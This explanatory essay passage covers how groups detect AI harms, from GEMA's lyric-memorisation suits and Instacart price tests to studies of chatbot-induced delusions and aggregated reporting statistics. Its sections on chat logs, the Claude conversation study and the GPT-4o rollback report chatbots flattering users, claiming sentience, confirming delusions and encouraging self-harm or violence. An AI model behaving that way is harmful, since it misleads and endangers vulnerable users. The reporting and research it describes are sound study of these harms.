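The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the nine lyrics, to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned from doing so, and to compensate GEMA. Each future breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000. GEMA lost one claim, about the false attribution of altered lyrics to their writers (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, 2025). OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

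### GEMA v. Suno

The second case concerned the music of six hits, among them "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and "Atemlos" again. This time GEMA gave the software much more help. Its staff and lawyers typed in each song's complete lyrics, its title and a style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but nothing about the melody or harmony. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), they made 338 attempts, including 176 for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan" and four for "Mambo No. 5".

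The judges compared Suno's outputs with the originals by ear and from sheet music. The version of "Atemlos" had the same key and tempo as the original and almost the same melody in the chorus. The version of "Rasputin" lacked much of the accompaniment and changed some of the tune, but kept the rhythm. Audio fingerprinting, which identifies particular recordings, would probably have missed both. GEMA's press release *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls the outputs "indistinguishable" from the originals. The court found only that the songs were recognisable despite the differences.

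Suno objected that the lyrics had dictated much of the rhythm and melody, and that GEMA had kept trying for months. The number of attempts matters if a match can happen by luck. Suno makes two recordings for each request, so GEMA had 352 versions of "Atemlos" to choose from. If each had a probability q of resembling the original by chance, the probability of at least one lucky match would be

1 − (1 − q)³⁵².

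That is about 30 per cent if q is one in 1,000, but only 0.04 per cent if q is one in a million. For a match of melody, chords, key and tempo through most of a song, q is probably tiny. GEMA could measure it with a control test, by entering the lyrics of songs written after Suno had trained the model and counting how often the software produced their tunes.

GEMA lost one argument because of the repeated attempts. German law gives copyright owners a specific right to control whether a work is made available for people to access whenever they choose. The court held that a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever she chooses. GEMA said it had received other infringing versions of the six songs, but it did not submit them. GEMA won instead under a broader right to communicate works to the public.

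On 31 July 2026, the court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright by using the songs for training in the United States, by storing memorised copies on German servers, and through its service and outputs. The court ordered Suno to stop, disclose its revenue and pay damages, but has not set the amount, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*. Suno said it was considering an appeal and that the court had misunderstood its technology and American law, according to iMusician's *End of Year Deadlines for Digital Music Distribution 2026*.

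A songwriter could not have brought the whole case alone. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that German law allowed the court to judge the copying in America only because the claimant was a collecting society. Courts elsewhere may not agree that a model contains copies. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that a British court had ruled the other way when the picture agency Getty sued Stability AI.

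### Detecting songs that a model has not memorised

Neither developer denied having trained on the songs, so neither case tested the situation that most songwriters face. Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting round the site's protection against downloading. If a developer denies using a song, the society has to prove the use from the model's behaviour, which works best for hits. Researchers think that models mainly memorise material that appears many times in the training data, and the lyrics of a hit appear on many websites. Suno argued that its model was too small to store even 1 per cent of its training data. If that is right, at least 99 per cent of the data may have shaped the model without leaving anything that a prompt could recover. So although output that closely matches a song is strong evidence of use, the lack of a match proves very little.

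A society is still much more likely than one songwriter to detect memorised songs. Suppose a model has memorised 1 per cent of all songs. A society that tests 300 songs at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one memorised song, while a songwriter who tests her own ten songs has about a 10 per cent chance. But each Munich injunction covers only the songs that GEMA tested, so a developer could comply by dealing with those songs and leaving any other memorised songs from the repertoire in the model.

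When the training data are secret, investigators can also measure how confidently a model predicts a text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and some developers let customers see these numbers. If the model gives the n words of a verse the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the verse's perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

If a model assigns each word of a verse a probability of 90 per cent, the verse has a perplexity of about 1.1, compared with 10 if each probability is 10 per cent. A very low perplexity for an original lyric suggests that the model was trained on it.

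This method produces many false leads. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which the Munich court cited. They had the model generate a lot of text, then used perplexity and related measures to choose 1,800 samples that it might have memorised. Only 604, about a third, had been memorised. To check samples against the training data, the researchers also needed OpenAI's help, which a society suing a developer is unlikely to get.

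Tracing an ordinary output to the songs that influenced it is harder still. In principle, a song's influence is the difference it makes to the probability of that output, which a developer could find by retraining the model without the song. Doing this for a million songs would take a million extra training runs, so any practical method has to approximate the influence. Measuring similarity takes less computation, but it can mislead. The verse of "Rasputin" resembles an old folk song, "Kâtibim", so if an output resembled only that verse, the similarity would not show which of the two songs the model had learned from.

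SUISA, the Swiss society, therefore wants developers to disclose their training data. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) calls this the only way to determine whether a developer used protected music. That claim is too strong for memorised hits but nearly true for other music. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary does not have to list individual songs.

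GEMA's tests showed what the models could produce, but only the developer can show how often users received a song. An investigator in a bar, by contrast, hears what customers hear. The court's orders to disclose the extent of the infringement are therefore important, but GEMA had to win before it could get them. Testing may also become harder. Suno told the court that it had begun to block requests containing copyrighted lyrics. Such a filter prevents some new copies, but it would also block the test that GEMA used, and the memorised songs would still be in the model.

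### An ASCAP for AI

Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, argue that collecting societies should sell AI licences now instead of waiting for the courts. More than 50 American lawsuits over AI training and outputs were pending in October 2025, and a ruling in one country does not bind courts in another. Large copyright owners can bargain for themselves, as News Corp and the Associated Press did with OpenAI. But a developer that trains on millions of books cannot negotiate with every author, and a blanket licence would make those negotiations unnecessary. Their paper appears on the website of the Copyright Clearance Center, an American body that sells one of the licences they describe.

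That licence lets businesses use articles and other works in AI tools internally. A similar Australian scheme lets companies put news articles into their prompts. Both are for businesses that use AI. A third licence, a British one for published text, is the only one aimed at developers training models. Gervais and Finlay name no developer that has bought it and give no payment figures for any of the three.

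The Swedish music society STIM launched an AI licence in September 2025, and its first customer was the start-up Songfox. The RSL Collective, which launched in the United States that month, openly models itself on ASCAP but represents websites. Its system lets a site publish licence terms that AI companies' software can read automatically. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium supported it at launch, but no leading AI developer had yet agreed to pay. GEMA says that before suing Suno, it repeatedly asked the company to take a licence and received no reply.

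Litigation has produced clearer results. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Because the settlement concerned pirated copies, it does not show what developers would pay for a licence to train.

Developers may not need a licence in some countries. Suno relied on two American rulings that training was a highly "transformative" use, which favours a fair use defence. The Munich court rejected that defence under American law, but American courts do not have to follow its ruling. Gervais and Finlay answer that a licence is worth buying because it removes the legal doubt. Whether it is worth buying depends, as it does for a bar owner, on how the fee compares with the risk of losing a lawsuit. For songs that leave no trace in the outputs, that risk is small unless the law forces disclosure.

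A society that collected the money would still have to divide it. Gervais and Finlay accept that societies will need to adapt their databases to track and allocate use by AI models, but nobody can yet measure each song's contribution reliably. Paying by popularity would favour hits, and so would paying for songs that the model has memorised. If a developer paid $10 million for ten million songs, an equal split would give each song a dollar, which might hardly be worth sending out.

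Societies also need their members' permission. GEMA's ordinary contracts already gave it rights over its members' music, but for both lawsuits it signed extra agreements with writers and publishers, and one with a dead lyricist's son, to remove any doubt that those rights covered AI. GEMA could do this for a few hits, but not for a whole repertoire. Extended collective licensing, which some countries have, might solve this. Once a society represents enough owners of a certain kind of work, the law applies its licence to the other owners too, unless they opt out. That would give developers much wider coverage, but a songwriter who has never heard of the scheme can't opt out or claim her share.

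## Comparing what many users of an AI system see

GEMA could recognise its songs in an AI system's output because it already had the originals. A shopper who sees a price set by software has nothing similar to check it against, so to learn whether the price is unusual, she has to find out what prices other shoppers see.

### The Instacart test

Instacart runs the largest online grocery marketplace in North America. Customers order through its app, and workers collect the goods from ordinary supermarkets. In 2022 it bought Eversight, a company whose AI software experiments with prices. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1 to 3 per cent. It also said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment", and that each would see only a few prices changed, and by a "negligible" amount.

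Three American organisations tested these prices in September 2025: the economic advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports and the non-profit news outlet More Perfect Union. They ran five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target. In four of them, volunteers joined an hour-long video call, selected the same store on Instacart and put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time. Everyone either chose in-store pickup or gave the store's address, so that delivery could not affect the price. They sent in screenshots and didn't buy anything. For the fifth test, the volunteers sat together in a conference room in Washington, D.C., about a mile from the store. The results looked the same as in the other four, which suggests that the shoppers' locations did not explain the price differences.

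In total, 437 people submitted data, but the researchers could use only 193 submissions, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. The other volunteers had left out items, chosen the wrong size of cereal box or shopped at the wrong store.

Instacart showed different shoppers different prices for 74 per cent of the items. On those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. One Safeway in Washington had five prices for a dozen eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79. Totals for identical baskets varied by about 7 per cent on average. In Seattle, 8 per cent of shoppers saw a total of $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

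### How many shoppers it takes

Suppose that an app shows each shopper one of two prices, chosen at random with equal chance. One shopper alone detects nothing. Two shoppers see different prices half the time. With n shoppers, the comparison fails only if all of them see the first price or all of them see the second, so the chance of detecting a difference is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

For ten shoppers, this is 99.8 per cent. A group needs more people if one of the prices is rare. If a share s of shoppers sees the rare price, the chance becomes 1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ:

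| Shoppers who compare | Each price shown to 50% | Rare price shown to 8% | Rare price shown to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 57% | 10% |
| 40 | practically 100% | 96% | 33% |
| 300 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 95% |

The five tests had an average of 39 usable submissions each, which was enough to find a price that 8 per cent of shoppers saw but often too few to find one that 1 per cent saw. Adding people to a test helps more than adding items, because Instacart sorted shoppers into groups and showed everyone in a group the same price for each item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and two people in the same group would have found no difference however many items they compared. If Instacart had instead set each item's price independently, two shoppers comparing 15 experimental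 items would almost certainly have seen different prices for at least one.

The shoppers also had to look at the same time, because shops sometimes change their prices for everybody. Suppose each of 20 items has a 5 per cent chance of a new price on any day. If two shoppers looked a day apart, they would find at least one difference 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), even if the shop treated all customers alike. One shopper can't replace the group by checking repeatedly. If the price changes, she can't tell whether it changed for everyone, and if the app has put her in a fixed group, she may never see the other prices.

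### What the price test could not show

The comparison established that prices differed, but not why. The researchers looked for links with age, race, gender, income and, for the Target stores, how often people used Instacart. They found only small differences that could have been due to chance. This fits Instacart's defence that it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. But groups of about 39 contain too few people of any particular age or income to rule out a weak demographic pattern. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, since many were Consumer Reports members and all were comfortable enough with technology to shop, take screenshots and follow a video call at once. This does little to weaken the finding that prices differed, but the share of ordinary customers who saw each price could be different.

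The test also could not show who was overcharged. Instacart said that most customers saw the "standard price". In Seattle, 62 per cent of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89, and 8 per cent saw the lowest, $3.99. If $4.89 was the standard price, a minority had received a discount, but if it was $3.99, nearly everyone had paid extra. Comparing shoppers' prices can't establish which was the standard price, and it would not detect an increase that the software applied equally to everyone.

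Groundwork Collaborative estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 per cent of what Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. This is closer to an upper limit than to a typical loss, because a family would lose that much only if it always saw the most expensive basket and would otherwise have seen the cheapest. Under random assignment, many families would sometimes be in the cheaper group, and even shoppers with the cheapest basket sometimes saw the highest price for a particular item.

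Instacart also said that the tests were short and involved only ten retail partners. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

The organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Within two weeks, at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Reuters had reported that the FTC was investigating. On 22 December, Instacart ended retailers' price tests on its platform, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. New York's attorney general asked the company for more information in January. Together, 193 sets of screenshots led within 13 days, without a lawsuit, to a change that no single shopper could have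 secured. But the company had a consumer brand to protect, and the evidence was easy to understand.

Retailers and food brands may still use Instacart to test promotions and discounts. In September, all the shoppers at one Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Shoppers would have to compare screens again to find out whether this continues.

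### The Human Line Project

The Instacart test worked because everybody could ask for the same box of crackers at the same moment. Nobody can repeat another person's months of conversation with a chatbot, so people who think a chatbot has harmed them can only compare their experiences afterwards.

Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old who had run a house-painting business in Quebec, began to organise such comparisons in March 2025, when his uncle was in a psychiatric hospital after coming to believe that an AI companion loved him. Brisson collected similar stories on Reddit and founded the Human Line Project, a non-profit that offers online support and helps researchers and lawyers, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. His first employee was Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who had spent about a month convinced that he and ChatGPT were developing a revolutionary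 mathematical theory.

The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer, shows what a user can learn from such a group. Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker, came to believe that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was alive. In April 2025, doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act. Because he had a history of trauma and drug use, he wondered for weeks whether his breakdown was a freak event that had more to do with his past. Then he read about Brisson and phoned him. Brisson said he knew of hundreds of similar cases involving different chatbots. Jim told his mental health worker, who agreed that his experience fitted the pattern. Other people's cases cannot prove what caused Jim's, but they gave him and his doctors a reason to consider an explanation they had missed.

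The group had collected 376 self-reported cases by April 2026. In early May the BBC reported 414 cases from 31 countries, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. The group's membership, which is counted separately, includes relatives and friends of the people harmed. Michigan Public (2026) reported around 200 members in January, and The Hustle later reported about 400.

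The 414 cases show that the problem exists in many countries and with several companies' products. They can't show how common it is, because nobody knows what share of the people harmed contact the group. The cases may not be typical either. Brisson works with the Tech Justice Law Project, which has sued OpenAI on behalf of Brooks and others, and the prospect of a lawsuit may attract people with especially serious stories. The group has no equivalent of a licence fee. Brisson pays for it with money from his earlier businesses, which he expects to last about 18 months.

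### Chat logs from 19 users

Chat logs are useful for studying delusions because people's memories of them are unreliable. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some had answered a public survey or reached the researchers through journalists. Others had given their logs to the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details before sharing them. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o.

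The researchers first read samples of the logs and listed behaviours that seemed worrying, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings. They began with 53 categories, which they call codes, and narrowed them to 28. They could not label every message themselves, so they used one of Google's Gemini models. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it, then scored from 0 to 10 how well the code applied. The researchers usually counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for codes about self-harm and violence.

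To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages by hand. The model's labels matched those of most human coders 77.9 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the human coders, and 0.61 among the human coders. Agreement was weak for some codes. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, the model's kappa was only 0.08, so the figures for that code are very unreliable.

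By this method, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in more than a third. One told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Such talk may keep people chatting, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to talk that way. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using the logs.

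Two researchers checked every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of the 133 violent ones, so automatic labels can contain many errors when a behaviour is rare. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 per cent of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. When users had violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in 33.3 per cent of cases and discouraged them in 16.7 per cent, according to the researchers' summary quoted in Futurism.

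These percentages describe 19 people, however many messages they wrote. A pattern that affects one in ten such users would be missing from all 19 logs about 14 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁹). The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the study has no unharmed users for comparison. If chatbots flatter most people just as much, flattery alone does not explain why these 19 became deluded. Detecting a biased hiring model from rejected applicants alone would be difficult for the same reason. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes describe what happened to the participants and cannot distinguish a delusional conversation from a normal one.

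Donated logs do let researchers follow one person's conversations over months and ask that person about them. For a companion study, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had been through such episodes. SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind both studies, is still asking the public for transcripts.

Donors take a risk because their logs may contain sexual messages, suicidal thoughts and the names of relatives. Moore and colleagues did not release their logs in full. Stanford's licence for DelusionEval, a related dataset, forbids researchers to publish excerpts in ways that make donors much easier to identify, and requires them to report any leak.

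### A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) started from ordinary use instead of known victims. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt moral judgements not their own, or act against their values.

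AI models screened and rated the conversations, and no researcher read them. A small Claude model first filtered out those with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for harm in the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. Where the rating was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user's regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. Software then grouped similar cases and summarised each group.

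Anthropic's own account of the study expresses the severe rates as follows, and the last column converts the paper's percentages in the same way:

| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The action figures look odd because the last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. Sharma and colleagues regard the signs of actual harm as a lower bound, since a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and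 lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

Rates this low are sensitive to small errors. A rate of 1 in 1,300 implies about 1,150 severe cases among 1.5 million conversations. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, or roughly two-thirds of the total. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This supports the broad pattern, but on a four-level scale, many of the cases rated severe could still be moderate.

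The study also shows why Anthropic could not rely on complaints. Users can give a Claude response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Among these rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably. A person who believes a delusion has no reason to report it, so a group like the Human Line Project will usually hear about it from her family, or from her only after she has recovered.

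### Who can calculate the rates

The Human Line Project could not have calculated these rates, even with many more cases. That requires a random sample of all conversations, including those of people who noticed nothing wrong. Only Anthropic had such a sample for Claude, because a private chat is normally visible only to the user and the company.

The company's view has gaps too. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs changed over many chats. Because Anthropic keeps conversations for only a limited time, the researchers had to look for a trend in conversations that users had rated. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude's behaviour, its users or the way people gave feedback had changed.

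Outsiders also depend on the company to explain how it counted. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the model, so other researchers can criticise the instructions. OpenAI has not disclosed how it made its 2025 estimate of the number of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. Even members of its expert council on well-being do not know, according to the Pulitzer Center.

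Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that might give early warning. In spring 2026, Anthropic tried a more limited form of access, letting three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). The groups were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude, more than earlier research had suggested.

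The outside groups saw only categories and percentages, never the conversations. This protected users but made mistakes hard to catch, because a badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category and nobody could read them to check. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not yet decided how far to expand it.

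Outside researchers could estimate rates without a company's help by recruiting a random panel of users who agree in advance to donate their conversations. If 1,000 people each gave 100 conversations, and severe distortion of beliefs occurred at the rate in Anthropic's study, the donated conversations would include about 77 cases. Many of those might come from a handful of people, which would make the estimate less precise. People with the most private conversations would be the most likely to refuse, so the panel would probably understate the problem. But researchers could follow the same users for months, across several companies' chatbots, and ask them later whether they had acted on what they were told.

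## Combining reports from the public

In April 2025, ChatGPT's users complained about a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People had begun to notice by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Some posted examples of ChatGPT supporting conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

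OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks did not stop the update. OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before releases. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The update also added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

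Users' ratings therefore probably helped make the model too flattering, and users' complaints later helped reveal the problem. A person may enjoy a flattering answer and give it a thumbs up, then change her mind when she sees that a hundred strangers received the same praise. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data that weekend, so the complaints were not its only evidence.

The fault was well suited to social media because it affected all kinds of users, anyone could reproduce it, and the results were often funny or alarming. Likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people agreed. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* contrasts this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described severe delusions that had developed over weeks of using ChatGPT. National magazines covered the threads, but as separate personal stories, and no similarly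 quick fix followed. The problem was also harder to fix, because many of the delusions had begun before the April update. A fault that affects only a few users, or looks dull in a screenshot, may get no attention.

### Reports, aggregation and action

Jessica Dai and her co-authors on that paper want a permanent system for finding such faults, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their bad experiences to an administrator, who analyses the reports together as they arrive and acts when certain patterns appear. Dai and her co-authors know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

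The administrator could be the developer, a customer or an outside body. A developer knows when it released each update and can fix the fault itself, but it can ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside body can go to the press or to court, but knows little beyond what the reports contain. A large customer has some of the advantages of each. One hospital system collects its clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, software that writes up medical appointments. If the scribe often makes a certain kind of error, the hospital system can warn its staff and press the supplier to fix it.

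Two American government systems show why analysing reports together matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a financial company to that company, which has to respond. Researchers have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and her co-authors know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing them together. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of possible side effects. Because a single report proves little, officials look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, which is a reason to investigate.

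Private groups have also used this approach. FairFare pools pay data from rideshare drivers, which has helped them organise and has influenced legislation. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, asked YouTube users to report videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them, and that people outside the English-speaking world were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. Such projects often depend on grants, and some end when the money runs out.

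### Which groups report too often

Some harms fall more heavily on one group than on others. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out how to detect this from reports alone. Let μ₀ be a group's share of everyone who uses a system, and μ its share of the reports. The test asks whether

μ > β × μ₀,

where β is a number that the administrator chooses. If β is 1.75 and the group makes up 20 per cent of a bank's loan applicants, the test asks whether it files more than 35 per cent of the reports.

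A group could exceed that figure because it suffers more harm or because its members are readier to report. To separate the two, let ρ be the number of reports per harmed person in the whole population, and ρ_G the same ratio within the group. The group's relative risk, RR, is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its members file μ/μ₀ times as many reports per person as average. Dividing by their relative tendency to report gives

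RR = (μ/μ₀) ÷ (ρ_G/ρ).

If the group over-reports by at most a factor b, then ρ_G/ρ is no more than b. When the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, it follows that

RR ≥ β/b.

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, the bank wrongly rejects 1,000 of them, and it receives 500 reports, or one for every two people harmed. The group has 2,000 applicants and files 175 of the reports, or 35 per cent. If its reporting rate is no more than 25 per cent above the average, it files at most 0.625 reports per harmed person. The bank must then have wrongly rejected at least 280 of its members, or 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all applicants.

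The weak point is b, which nobody can learn from the reports. If the group might over-report by 75 per cent, the lower bound falls to 1 and the test proves nothing about its risk. The test will also miss a group that suffers twice the average harm but is half as likely to report it, because that group will file exactly its share of reports. Such under-reporting could easily occur among people who distrust the administrator or have never heard of the system.

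A second formula allows for false reports explicitly. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate for the whole population. If t is greater than f, the proportion of the group that suffered harm is at least

(β − f)/(t − f).

Suppose β is 1.5, f is 1 and t is 2. The group would report at the average rate if nobody in it had been harmed, and at twice that rate if everybody had. A rate of 1.5 is halfway between those two rates, so at least half the group must have been harmed.

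The test compares groups, so it would probably have missed ChatGPT's flattery, which affected every group. To detect a fault like that, an administrator would have to compare the overall rate of reports before and after the update.

### Testing as reports arrive

Waiting a year before analysing the reports would let the harm continue, but checking repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst runs a standard test with a 5 per cent error rate at ten equally spaced points as the data build up, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent.

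Dai and colleagues compare three ways of dealing with this, and the one they favour works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group files exactly 35 per cent of the reports, the threshold in the loan example. Suppose the gambler thinks the true figure is 50 per cent. She can place a bet that multiplies her money by 50/35 (about 1.43) when a report comes from the group, and by 50/65 (about 0.77) when it doesn't. If the group's true share is 35 per cent, her money on average stays the same:

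0.35 × 50/35 + 0.65 × 50/65 = 1.

If the true share is 50 per cent, her money tends to grow by about 5 per cent per report.

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $10 is at most 1 in 10, however long the gambler plays. So an administrator who raises the alarm when the money reaches $10 has at most a 10 per cent risk of a false alarm, even if she checks after every report. Since nobody knows the group's true share in advance, the actual method adjusts the size of each bet as reports come in.

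Testing many groups creates another problem, because some will seem over-represented by luck. With 29 groups and a 10 per cent risk for each, an administrator could expect up to three false alarms. The standard correction divides the 10 per cent among the groups, so that each gambler has to reach $290 instead of $10. The number of reports needed rises more slowly than the target, because winnings compound. For a group that files 50 per cent of the reports, it takes about 49 reports to reach $10, 120 to reach $290, and 149 to reach the $1,150 needed with 115 groups.

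Small groups take much longer to flag. A group with 2 per cent of the applicants and 5 per cent of the reports is over-represented by the same factor as one with 20 per cent and 50 per cent. But flagging the smaller group among 29 groups would take about 1,900 reports, compared with 120 for the larger one. Songwriters with few plays have a similar disadvantage when a society samples radio.

### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

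Dai and colleagues tried their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of the vaccinated population from official figures, and set β at 2. Then they replayed the 2021 reports in the order they arrived. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, when most of them were not yet eligible for a vaccine. With β at 3, it flagged the two groups after 80 and 302 reports, respectively.

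Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk, so the test identified the right group, possibly sooner than researchers did at the time. But Dai and colleagues already knew to look for myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients. An administrator who monitored 100 possible side effects in all 29 groups would need a stricter threshold, and roughly 80 per cent more reports to reach it.

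The mortgage experiment was harder. It used data on 183,000 applicants to three of the largest American lenders in 2019, and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy ratio of debt to income. No reporting system existed for these applicants, so Dai and colleagues simulated one in three ways. In the first, 90 per cent of the rejected applicants with healthy ratios filed a report, but only 10 per cent of those with the worst ratios. In the second, every rejected applicant did. In the third, which they considered unlikely, the percentages in the first were reversed. The table gives the average number of reports that the betting test needed to flag its first group:

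| β | Mostly healthy applicants report | All rejected applicants report | Mostly struggling applicants report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows. On average, the first group flagged had 1.65 to 1.98 times the average risk, so the test usually flagged people who were worse off.

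That is encouraging, because in the third simulation one group over-reported by a factor of 2.7. With β at 1.2, the formula would then guarantee a relative risk of only 0.44, which is useless. The test did better than its guarantee on these data, but it might not on others. It also detected a disparity without identifying its cause. Lenders consider factors other than debt, such as credit history, so some of these refusals may have been justified.

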